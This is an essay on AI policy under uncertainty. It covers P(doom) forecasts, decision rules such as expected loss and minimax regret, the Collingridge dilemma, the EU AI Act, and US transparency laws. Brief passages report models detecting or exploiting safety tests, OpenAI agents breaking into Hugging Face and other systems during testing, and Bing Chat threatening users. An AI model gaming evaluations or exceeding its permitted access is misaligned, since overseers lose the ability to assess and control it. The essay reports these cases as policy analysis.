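The popularity of the 10% estimate is not good evidence for it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% from 241 language models asked the AI Impacts question. Nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than human experts give. The models had probably learned the number from published surveys. People who work on AI read the same surveys and talk to one another, so their agreement may also come partly from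 repetition.

The economist Tim Harford doubts that exchanging probabilities of human extinction helps anyone. In a Financial Times column of September 2026, he recalled Philip Tetlock's method of holding forecasters accountable by defining an event, setting a deadline and waiting. This method works badly for extinction, because nobody would be left to compare the forecasts if it happened, and survival would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. If one person gives extinction a 10% chance by 2035 and another gives it 1%, survival to 2035 favours the lower estimate by only 99 to 90.

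Harford also thinks that an accurate number can leave out what matters. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want in the 1980s and 1990s, but never seriously considered whether it would come from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. A government that believes in a 10% chance of catastrophe still doesn't know whether to worry most about engineered viruses, cyberattacks or a struggle for control of the army. He suspects that people sometimes quote P(doom) to avoid discussing those specifics. He may be right, but the estimates can still help a government decide whether to discuss them, since a minister who believed the risk was one in a million would have little reason to.

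He sees more promise in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that involves Tetlock. In it, AI systems estimate the chances of disasters that AI might cause, from the loss of £1 billion or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest disaster below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, and the chance of a disaster of that size from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, at 8.5% by 2050. Language models tend to repeat published numbers, so these forecasts also need a track record before anyone relies on them.

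If AI causes several losses of £1 billion in the next few years, people will be able to check whether forecasts of such losses were well calibrated. Those losses may also help people estimate how often larger ones will occur, because many kinds of events, including earthquakes and wars, become rarer in a regular way as their size increases. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's population would kill about 800 million people, or 800,000 times as many as one that killed a thousand. If frequency is inversely proportional to size, disasters that kill at least 800 million people are 800,000 times rarer than those that kill at least a thousand, but if it falls with the square root of size, they are only about 900 times rarer.

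Records of small disasters could help distinguish between these possibilities only if the records were very good and large disasters had similar causes. A thousand deaths from faulty medical software would provide a lot of evidence about hospitals but very little about whether an AI system might try to take control of a government.

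## How to plan when probabilities are unreliable

A minister setting this year's AI budget cannot wait for a record of small disasters to build up. She has to use today's forecasts, although forecasts of AI's effects have been poor. She can borrow some methods from people who plan reservoirs and sea walls without knowing how much rain will fall in 2060.

### Weighing futures by probability

The usual way to plan is to list the possible futures, give each a probability, estimate how each policy would do in each future, and choose the policy with the best average result. Suppose the minister thinks AI might have small effects, large effects that come gradually, or large effects that come fast. She could take no action. She could prepare broadly, for example by hiring people who can test AI systems and by strengthening hospitals and unemployment insurance. Or she could strictly limit what AI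 companies may build. Her advisers estimate the country's losses in each case, on a scale where 100 is the worst:

| Policy | Small effects | Large, gradual effects | Large, fast effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Broad preparation | 10 | 15 | 50 |
| Strict limits | 45 | 25 | 20 |

Strict limits cost 45 even if AI turns out to matter little, because the country does without useful products.

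If the three futures have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, preparation has the lowest expected loss, at 19.5 (0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 50), compared with 32 for no action and 34 for limits. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, limits have the lowest expected loss, at 26, compared with 35 for preparation and 68 for no action.

This method requires a complete list of futures, a probability for each, and a single scale on which to compare lost jobs with lost lives. Critics mostly object to the probabilities, but rough ones are sometimes enough. Given these losses, preparation is better than limits if the chance of fast effects is below 25%, and worse if it is above about 54%, however the minister divides the rest between the other two futures. If she is sure only that the chance is below 20%, she can still choose preparation over limits.

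A planner who refuses to state probabilities still implies them by what she chooses. If the minister wants the lowest expected loss and takes no action, she must think that small effects have more than a 71% chance. If she states that number, other people can challenge it. Rough probabilities are therefore usually better than none, but they don't show which option is best when the plausible range runs from well below 25% to well above 54%. Informed people disagree about the chance of fast AI progress by at least that much.

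### Testing a plan against many futures

The most common response to deep uncertainty is to change the assumptions and check whether the conclusion still holds, according to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of the computer models economists use to study climate policy. The minister has already tried two sets of probabilities, and they led to different conclusions.

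She could also plan around scenarios, descriptions of how the future might go. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts this way. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would do enormous damage. By the same reasoning, a government should have a plan for very fast AI progress even if most of its advisers expect slower progress.

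The best-known success of scenario planning comes from the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his colleagues had its managers think through a sharp rise in the price of oil before one occurred in 1973. Much of what people know about this case comes from Wack's own account, and companies whose scenarios were useless had less reason to write about them.

Scenarios can also mislead planners, because a vivid story seems more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked a second group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland was, followed by the same break in relations. The second group gave a higher probability, although an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break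 for any reason. A minister who has just read *AI 2027* could likewise overestimate the chance of a struggle over superintelligence, and give too little thought to a slow decline in jobs for school leavers.

Robust decision making, a method RAND researchers helped develop, reduces this danger by starting from a plan instead of a story. Analysts run the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions on a computer and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan and run it again. They consider probabilities only at the end, when deciding whether the remaining failures are likely enough to be worth preventing. The aim is a robust policy, one that does acceptably across many futures. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) mentions the method's use in planning for water, energy and coasts.

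In one such study, for a water agency in Southern California, the existing plan became very expensive mainly when the climate turned drier, water imports fell, and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time. The agency could learn this without a climate forecast, and it could reduce the risk cheaply by helping customers waste less water. Lempert (2025) argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that searching for better predictions can even be dangerous if people put off decisions until they have them.

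The method is harder to use for AI. Hydrologists have good models of how water moves through a river basin, but economists have nothing comparable for an economy in which machines do most of the research. A planner could at least test her policy under several assumptions about how strongly AI speeds up AI research, since Ord's equation shows that two years of data may fit all of them.

Even a thousand computer runs leave out futures that nobody imagined. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tests climate policies against 100 different model structures, but it takes all of them from published research. Planners can partly protect themselves against surprises by funding resources that are useful in many kinds of crisis. Sarma and colleagues suggest technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, and international forums, which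 should keep their value even if future AI works quite differently from today's. But even general resources like these help with only some problems. A government laboratory that can test AI systems for dangerous knowledge of biology won't help much if the surprise is a collapse in the value of office buildings.

### Choosing the smallest regret

If the minister won't use probabilities at all, she could choose the policy whose worst result is least bad. In the table, the worst result is 100 for no action, 50 for preparation and 45 for strict limits, so she would choose strict limits. Compared with preparation, that is 5 points better in the worst case but 35 points worse if AI's effects are small. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* says this rule often gives results that are too conservative.

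In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed looking at regret instead. The regret of a policy in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best available policy in that future:

R(policy, future) = L(policy, future) − L(best policy for that future, future)

The planner finds the largest regret that each policy could cause and chooses the policy with the smallest. The lowest possible losses in the three futures are 0, 15 and 20, and a policy's regret in each future is its loss minus that amount. Taking no action has regrets of 0, 25 and 80, preparation has 10, 0 and 30, and limits have 45, 10 and 0. The planner chooses preparation because its largest regret is 30, compared with 80 for no action and 45 for limits.

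Suppose, however, that one adviser thinks fast change would overwhelm the hospitals and the insurance system, so that preparation would leave a loss of 70 instead of 50. The largest regret from preparation is then 50, so the method now selects strict limits, whose largest regret is 45. The minister no longer has to argue about how likely fast change is, but has to argue about how much preparation would help if it came, and forecasters also find the effects of AI and of policy hard to predict. Moving the dispute from probabilities to losses can still be useful, since it is easier to investigate whether an insurance office could handle a million new claims than to agree on the probability of an intelligence explosion.

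In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out another weakness of the rule, which is that adding an option it rejects can change which of the other options it selects. Suppose someone adds a complete halt to AI development, with losses of 80, 60 and 0. The rule rejects the halt because its largest regret is 80. But the halt lowers the best possible loss in the fast future to 0, which raises the largest regret of preparation to 50. The largest regret of limits is still 45, so the minister would switch from preparation to limits. An official who wanted limits could bring this about by putting a halt on the list.

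The rule also gives every listed future the same weight, whether its chance is one in two or one in a million. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* uses a sensible compromise, averaging over uncertain numbers within each model, where probabilities are easier to defend, and applying the regret rule only across models. This approach favours faster emissions cuts. Economists have also used regret to decide how much to invest in agricultural research when they don't know how population and income will grow.

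### Waiting, and what should end the wait

A planner can also put off the decisions that are hardest to reverse. If the minister could wait to choose until she knew which future was coming, she would take no action if effects were small, prepare if they were gradual, and impose limits if they were fast. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, her expected loss would be 8.5 (0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 20) instead of 19.5.

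But waiting helps only if the information arrives while there is still time to act on it. Suppose that even the best response would leave a loss of 80 once fast change became obvious. Waiting would then have an expected loss of 20.5, slightly worse than preparing at once.

London's flood defences show how waiting can work. The current plan keeps the Thames Barrier in use and puts off choosing a replacement until about 2040, while the authorities measure how fast the sea is rising. If the sea rose 5 millimetres a year and a new barrier took 20 years to build, they would have to start when the water was 10 centimetres below the dangerous level. AI leaves much less time. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every six months and a new law takes two years. The ability will double four times before the law is ready, so the government has to start when the ability is only a sixteenth of the dangerous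 level and many people still think it harmless.

Planners therefore try to name triggers in advance, meaning observable events that start an agreed action. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI doing more than half of AI research. If either happens, a government should revise any plan that assumes AGI is far away. The second trigger might come with little warning, since Anthropic's own figure for AI-led research rose from 1% to 26% in about five months.

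Governments can base different policies on different kinds of evidence. They should base security measures on what a system can do in tests, because a model that can help design a disease is dangerous as soon as it exists. They can base help for workers on job losses and wages, but legislators need years to set up retraining and better insurance, so they have to build those systems before they know how many people will use them. Governments should fund research continuously, since stopping and starting with each new forecast wastes money.

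Sarma and colleagues would use triggers to start a fresh assessment rather than a fixed, automatic response. They note that AI systems have passed professional exams and spread to millions of users, and no single milestone changed policy very much. Experts will argue about what a milestone means when it comes, and the right response will depend on circumstances nobody could foresee.

This is reasonable, but the same history can support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps the milestones changed so little because nobody had to do anything when AI reached them. If the minister prepares now and adds limits when a trigger shows that fast change has begun, the loss in the fast future falls from 50 to 30. Her expected loss is then 15.5 with the first set of probabilities and 23 with the second, both lower than under any of the original policies. But the advantage shrinks if the government might ignore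 the trigger. With a 60% chance of fast change, the expected loss is 35 − 12q, where q is the chance that the government acts, so the plan beats immediate limits only if q is above 75%. A government could bind itself to publish a decision within a fixed time without settling in advance what it will decide. Legislators and companies can also write triggers into laws or internal policies.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. A 20% chance of a serious accident is little help to the minister unless she knows whether she can change it. If the chance is 25% without testing and 10% with it, she can compare the difference with the cost of testing. She also needs some reason to think that testing causes the difference.

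### What to do early and what to leave

Sarma and colleagues partly accept, especially for security, the common argument that governments should plan for AGI to arrive soon because preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. But they point out that this argument can justify almost any amount of precaution. Poorly designed rules protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted as a result. If AGI comes within a few years, as some company leaders expect, much of the preparation will be too late.

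MacAskill and Moorhouse try to separate the problems that need work now from those that can wait. They argue that some problems will come before any trustworthy superintelligence does, and that some solutions will work only if people start on them before then. They are responding to the view that everything depends on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what its developers or users intend. On that view, if alignment fails, humans lose control permanently, and if it succeeds, superintelligent AI can solve the other problems.

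An agreement to share power, for example, is easier to reach while no country or company knows whether it will lead. Once one is ahead, it will have little reason to sign. Early decisions can also set precedents. If courts begin by treating digital minds as ordinary property, companies will build businesses on that rule and resist any change to it. Some institutions take years to reform. And if AI speeds up technology as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, there may be very little time to think. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American discussions during the Cuban missile crisis, believed that his brother's government would have chosen a different and much riskier course if it had needed to decide within 24 hours.

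They would therefore start now to set rules for digital minds and for property in space, make powerful leaders accountable, and remove regulations that make it needlessly hard for officials to use AI. They would also build AI tools that help groups negotiate and make decisions, so that people already trust the tools when a crisis comes. By the same reasoning, a problem can wait if it will arise only after good AI advice is available and if waiting rules out no solutions. One example might be designing a defence against a weapon that nobody yet knows how to build. But leaving a problem for later means relying on future AI systems to be both capable and trustworthy.

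Some of these measures would help in all of the minister's futures. For example, officials who can use AI competently are worth having even if its effects are small. Others could reduce one risk but increase another. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties to keep access to the most advanced AI and want data centres spread among democracies, so that no small group can seize power. But wide access could also give more people dangerous abilities. A government that fears engineered viruses more than dictatorship might therefore reject the proposal, even if it agreed with MacAskill and Moorhouse about how fast AI would advance.

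### Policy in the dark

All these methods assume that the planner can judge how bad each outcome would be. Bostrom's *Technological revolutions: Ethics and policy in the dark* (2007) questions this assumption. A technological revolution has long-term effects that nobody can predict. It also changes culture, and perhaps human nature, so the people who live with the results may value different things from the people who chose them. Even the effect of one person's choice is hard to judge, since an inventor who refuses to build something may only delay it until somebody else does.

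Agriculture is his most useful example. *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), a short version of the argument, describes how the first farmers' diet and quality of life got worse, at least at first, while their numbers grew enormously. Denser populations later developed technology and culture much faster. If hunter-gatherers had tried to fill in a table of losses for farming, they could perhaps have foreseen the poorer diet, but hardly the rise of cities. Even if someone had described a city to them, they might have disagreed with us about whether it was a loss.

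Bostrom thinks studying earlier revolutions could make people more modest about long-term predictions and more alert to effects they tend to miss, such as changes in the balance of power between states or in what people want. It might also lead them to ask which further inventions a technology will make possible, and to pay more attention to the institutions that gather information and decide about regulation and funding. The last suggestion is the most practical, because if nobody can write a good plan for the next 50 years, it matters more whether the people in charge can notice their mistakes.

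Bostrom returned to the question with two colleagues in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020). They ask what would be unusual about a world with superintelligence, and which considerations should therefore count for more than they do in ordinary politics. They call this a "vector field approach" because it gives a direction for changing policy from its current position, without specifying a final destination. A government can use such advice without a detailed forecast, though it still has to believe that the direction is right.

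### If unforeseen effects dominate

Some philosophers worry that the effects we can't foresee may be so much larger than those we can that the foreseen ones give us no guidance at all. James Lenman raised this in 2000 against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. He argued that we have no idea what most of the consequences of our actions will be, so the theory can't tell us what to do. Philosophers call this condition cluelessness.

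In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves uses the example of someone who stops to help an old woman across a road to show how the effects of a small kindness can last. Both of them then arrive everywhere a little later that day and delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people are going to conceive a child, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which child they conceive. The actions of that child and its descendants will then change what happens for as long as there are people.

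The unforeseen effects probably don't cancel out either. Suppose helping the woman does 1 unit of good and has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to do 1 unit of good or 1 unit of harm. The typical size of their total grows with the square root of the number of effects, and here it averages about 80 units of either good or harm, so the chance that helping turns out better than not helping is only about 50.4%.

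But the expected value of helping is still 1 unit. For every story in which helping the woman leads to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The expected difference between the two choices therefore comes entirely from the foreseen effect. This reply depends on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle because it gives contradictory answers when we divide up the possibilities in different ways. Greaves agrees that it can't hold without restriction, but thinks it clearly holds for two stories that match in every detail except the action that starts them. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), Elinor Mason doubts that anyone can prove the principle, but argues that without it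 we would have to give up practical reasoning altogether, whatever our moral theory.

Greaves finds another kind of cluelessness harder to dismiss. Sometimes we have reasons to think that an action's long-term effects will be better than the alternative's, other reasons to think they will be worse, and no agreed way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her main example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Saving children's lives also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out. She adds that governments face the same difficulty in any large decision, such as whether to go to war.

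Strict limits on AI fit her description well. They might give people time to solve safety problems, or let a less careful country take the lead. They might also delay new medicines, and the resulting deaths would be hard to compare with a small change in the risk of a permanent dictatorship. Nobody has matched each of these arguments with an equally plausible argument for the opposite effect.

Greaves tentatively suggests that a reasonable person in this position should hold more than one set of probabilities instead of choosing between them. Suppose the minister finds her two earlier sets (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6) equally reasonable. Preparation is best under one set and limits are best under the other. On a permissive rule, she may choose either option, because neither beats the other under both sets. On a strict rule, she may choose neither, because each is worse than the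 other under one of the sets. On a third view, it is indeterminate which option is permissible, and Greaves thinks this best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

But the minister can still rule out doing nothing, so long as the table includes the effects that matter and both sets of probabilities are reasonable. Preparation has a lower expected loss than no action under both sets, 19.5 against 32 and 35 against 68, so even the permissive rule does not allow her to do nothing. Someone who thinks that preparation would have large unforeseen harms, perhaps by creating agencies that later abuse their powers, would have to add those harms to the table before ruling out inaction.

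*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's two kinds of case can't really be separated, and that the problem is worse than she believes. Greaves is unsure how much the problem should trouble us. People choose careers and decide whether to have children under the same kind of uncertainty, and most don't conclude that they have no reason to prefer one choice to another.

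## How to regulate a technology whose effects are unknown

Legislators also have to decide without knowing what AI will do, and their mistakes can last for decades because companies, courts and officials organise their work around the law. A country can therefore get stuck with a harmful technology, a badly designed law, or both.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

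In the 1920s American companies began adding lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly. By the 1970s, when researchers had strong evidence that lead in exhaust fumes harmed children, carmakers had designed engines for leaded petrol and oil companies had built refineries to supply it. The United States took more than 20 years to phase out leaded petrol. Some of the early ignorance was avoidable. Doctors warned about the additive in 1925, after several workers who made it had died of lead poisoning, but for decades afterwards industry paid for most of the research.

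Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, so he wanted people to choose technologies that they could easily correct after discovering a mistake, and to look for mistakes early. He later called this approach intelligent trial and error. It favours small changes, flexible equipment and decisions spread among many people, and counts against projects such as nuclear power stations, which take years to build and are hard to alter afterwards.

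Suppose a hospital group is installing an AI records system. It would save £10 million a year if it dismissed its clerks and scrapped the old software, or £8 million a year if it kept a few clerks and a working copy of the software. After five years, an unforeseen problem may force it to withdraw the system, which would cost £60 million under the first option and £10 million under the second. The second option gives up £10 million in savings over the five years but avoids £50 million in costs if the system is withdrawn, so it is better if the chance of withdrawal is above 20% (10/50). The managers have to estimate that chance, but they don't need to know what problem would cause the withdrawal.

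Some AI systems are much easier to correct than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it the same day, but a company that lets anyone download its model can never get all the copies back. Trial and error also cannot deal with a mistake such as helping someone release an engineered disease, because there may be no chance to try again.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly about a technology becoming entrenched, and the evidence dilemma adds the risk that ineffective rules will become entrenched too.

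Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. More models can now distinguish a test from real use, or exploit loopholes in the test, so testers might miss a dangerous ability. They could know less about a new model than they knew about the one before, whereas in Collingridge's account information improves as a technology spreads.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as choosing job applicants or marking exams. It set few requirements for the rest.

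This was reasonable for products with one purpose. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months later, has no particular purpose. The same model can mark an exam, write a poem or compare job applicants, and its developer doesn't know which of these a customer will ask for. The Act's basic design was therefore out of date before it became law. Legislators kept the categories, added separate rules for general-purpose models, and passed the Act in 2024.

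The added rules anticipate surprises fairly well because officials can depart from the main threshold in either direction. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that it may consider how many people use the model and what tools the model can access. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception.

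The Commission also has to update the threshold as technology advances, which is difficult because the right direction depends on which models it wants to cover. Earlier estimates suggest that the computing power in the largest training runs grows 3.75-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5, for better chips and larger spending) and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At those rates, the threshold would have to rise about 14-fold in two years (3.75²) to keep covering only the most advanced models, but fall ninefold (3²) to keep covering models with the abilities of 2024. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of about 127.

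The Commission would raise the threshold to single out the most advanced models. But a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2024 is just as dangerous after better models appear, unless defences have improved. The threshold also counts only the computing power used in training, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers have recently made large gains by letting models use more computing power when answering.

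The powers to amend the list of high-risk uses are narrower. Article 7, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, lets the Commission add a use only if it belongs to an area already on the list, such as education, employment or law enforcement. Companion chatbots, which some people treat as friends or partners, don't fit any of these areas well. The European Commission's *Article 112* requires a yearly review of the list, but the Commission doesn't have to report on whether to extend the areas until August 2028, and legislators would then have to agree to any extension. The Act can therefore adapt more easily to unexpected uses within the listed areas than to those outside them.

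The EU also delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. Most of the rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and some from a year later. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the amending law, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The rules for most high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Hiring software, for example, will come under the full rules more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed them.

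From 2 December 2026, the same amending law bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over such images made with its chatbot, Grok. The EU can evidently act within a year on an obvious harm that almost nobody defends, but it has taken far longer to act on harms that are only probable and spread across many industries.

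The European Commission began enforcing the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as claiming that "Europe anticipated this development". She was partly right, because the rules already named cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks that developers must address, and the break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks earlier had involved both. But the 2021 proposal wasn't written with such an event in mind. The Act also deals mainly with models on the market and exempts much of the earlier research and testing, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

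*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers began. In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Some were about safety, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, officials can evaluate a model themselves, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed. An open letter to EU leaders that month complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. A developer that understates its computing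 power might escape those duties.

### Acting early as a precaution

One answer to the dilemma is to restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

A good argument for regulating before a disaster happens is that a run of safe years is weak evidence of safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986. Even if each launch had carried a one-in-ten risk of disaster, there would have been a 39% chance of nine safe launches (0.9⁹). If AI systems could cause an irreversible catastrophe, regulators who wait for the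 first one will act too late.

Precaution worked well for the ozone layer. In 1974 two chemists calculated that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would damage it. In 1978 the United States banned most sprays that used these gases, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

However, the chemists had identified particular gases and explained how they did damage, and manufacturers could soon switch to substitutes. A regulator who doesn't know what effects AI will have doesn't know what to restrict. If she requires developers to prove a general-purpose model harmless before releasing it, she will block nearly every such model, because nobody can check all the ways one might be used. If she restricts only what seems dangerous today, she may restrict the wrong thing, as the Commission did in 2021. Precaution is much easier to justify when someone can describe how the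 harm would happen and nobody could undo it, as with engineered viruses, than when the worry is about AI's effects in general.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a precautionary bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that rules for AI must rest on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had urged him to veto it because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

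### Waiting for evidence of harm

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep the existing rules until we understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of ordinary computers. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, takes a more moderate position, arguing that the more a policy commits a government, the stronger the evidence for it should be.

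The best argument for waiting is the poor record of forecasts. If a government had passed a law in 2013 to protect the jobs that Frey and Osborne considered most exposed to automation, the law would have covered accountants but not writers or programmers. If it had waited ten years, the government would have known much more about which jobs to protect.

Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence regulators are waiting for is biased. Companies choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. For example, counting the insults a model produces is easier than detecting a subtle preference for some people's names. And many AI researchers work for the companies that regulation would affect, or take money from them.

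The first of these problems can be serious even if every published fact is true. Suppose a certain kind of accident happens ten times a year, and each accident independently has a 10% chance of being disclosed by the company involved. People outside the companies would have a 35% chance of hearing about none that year (0.9¹⁰), and might conclude that such accidents don't happen.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s, and point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. The criticism about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong. The comparison with tobacco is weaker, because large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1965, whereas the disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent had not happened.

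Anyone waiting for evidence of AI systems breaking into other people's computers now has it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). There is still no comparable evidence of AI systems causing mass casualties.

### Requiring information first

A third approach is to make companies produce the evidence. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring packets to list their ingredients is process regulation. If regulators don't know whether an ingredient is harmful, they may have a reason to postpone a ban, but they also have a reason to require the list.

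"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 measures that any government could adopt without first deciding which risks are real. For example, developers would have to register their most advanced models, let outsiders assess the risks, report serious incidents and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. By the paper's count in February 2025, the EU had enacted nine of the measures in full and five in part, and the United States had fully enacted only one.

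These duties have to be compulsory because companies have reasons to avoid keeping written records. Lawyers commonly warn firms that an engineer's email about a possible danger may help the other side in court. If the law requires every developer to write down its risks, a careful company no longer puts itself at a disadvantage by doing so. One of the 15 measures would also let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, so unusually poor documents could count against it.

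The two sides of the dispute have moved closer together. After his veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Its leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and its lead writers included Bommasani, both of whom had signed the 2024 article. The report recommended transparency, outside assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It also accepted careful modelling and historical experience as evidence, alongside harms that have already occurred. These recommendations are very close to what Casper and colleagues had asked for. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence a government should need before it goes beyond such measures and imposes bans and limits.

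California turned much of this into law in 2025 with SB 53, which gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. Together, the New York and Illinois laws cover safety reporting, audits and incident disclosure.

Congress has been slower. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would make the largest developers publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date applies Collingridge's remedy to a law, because supporters have to defend the rules again once more is known. It also lets good rules lapse when legislators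 are busy or divided. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would have replaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began to rewrite it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. States could then try stricter rules, and other states could see how those worked before copying them. But companies would have to comply with several sets of rules at once, the usual objection to state regulation.

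The new version would also require companies to disclose their use of AI to build new AI and to have that use audited. This would help because laboratories own nearly all the data on how fast AI is speeding up its own development. Sarma and colleagues explain that a single company may hesitate to measure or share this data because competitors and regulators could use it against the company. If the law required the same figures from every company, none would be at a disadvantage for publishing first.

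Casper and colleagues answer the complaint that reporting is a burden by saying that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. Others fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded people. Both answers seem reasonable, at least for companies above the draft bill's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

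More seriously, incident reports cover only what somebody recognises as an incident. The draft bill defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. If firms gradually stop hiring young people, the change has no specific date and no single developer caused it. Laws like these will therefore produce much better evidence about accidents than about AI's indirect effects. To measure those effects, governments will need payroll records, repeated surveys and officials whose job is to examine them.

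Information also protects people only if someone can act on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers from many countries agree on, asks governments to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure". But a government that collects thousands of pages from developers and has only a few dozen people to read them may learn very little.

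### Building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor propose a fourth answer in *AI as Normal Technology*. They would put less effort into predicting or preventing particular dangers and more into helping society withstand harm, whatever its cause.

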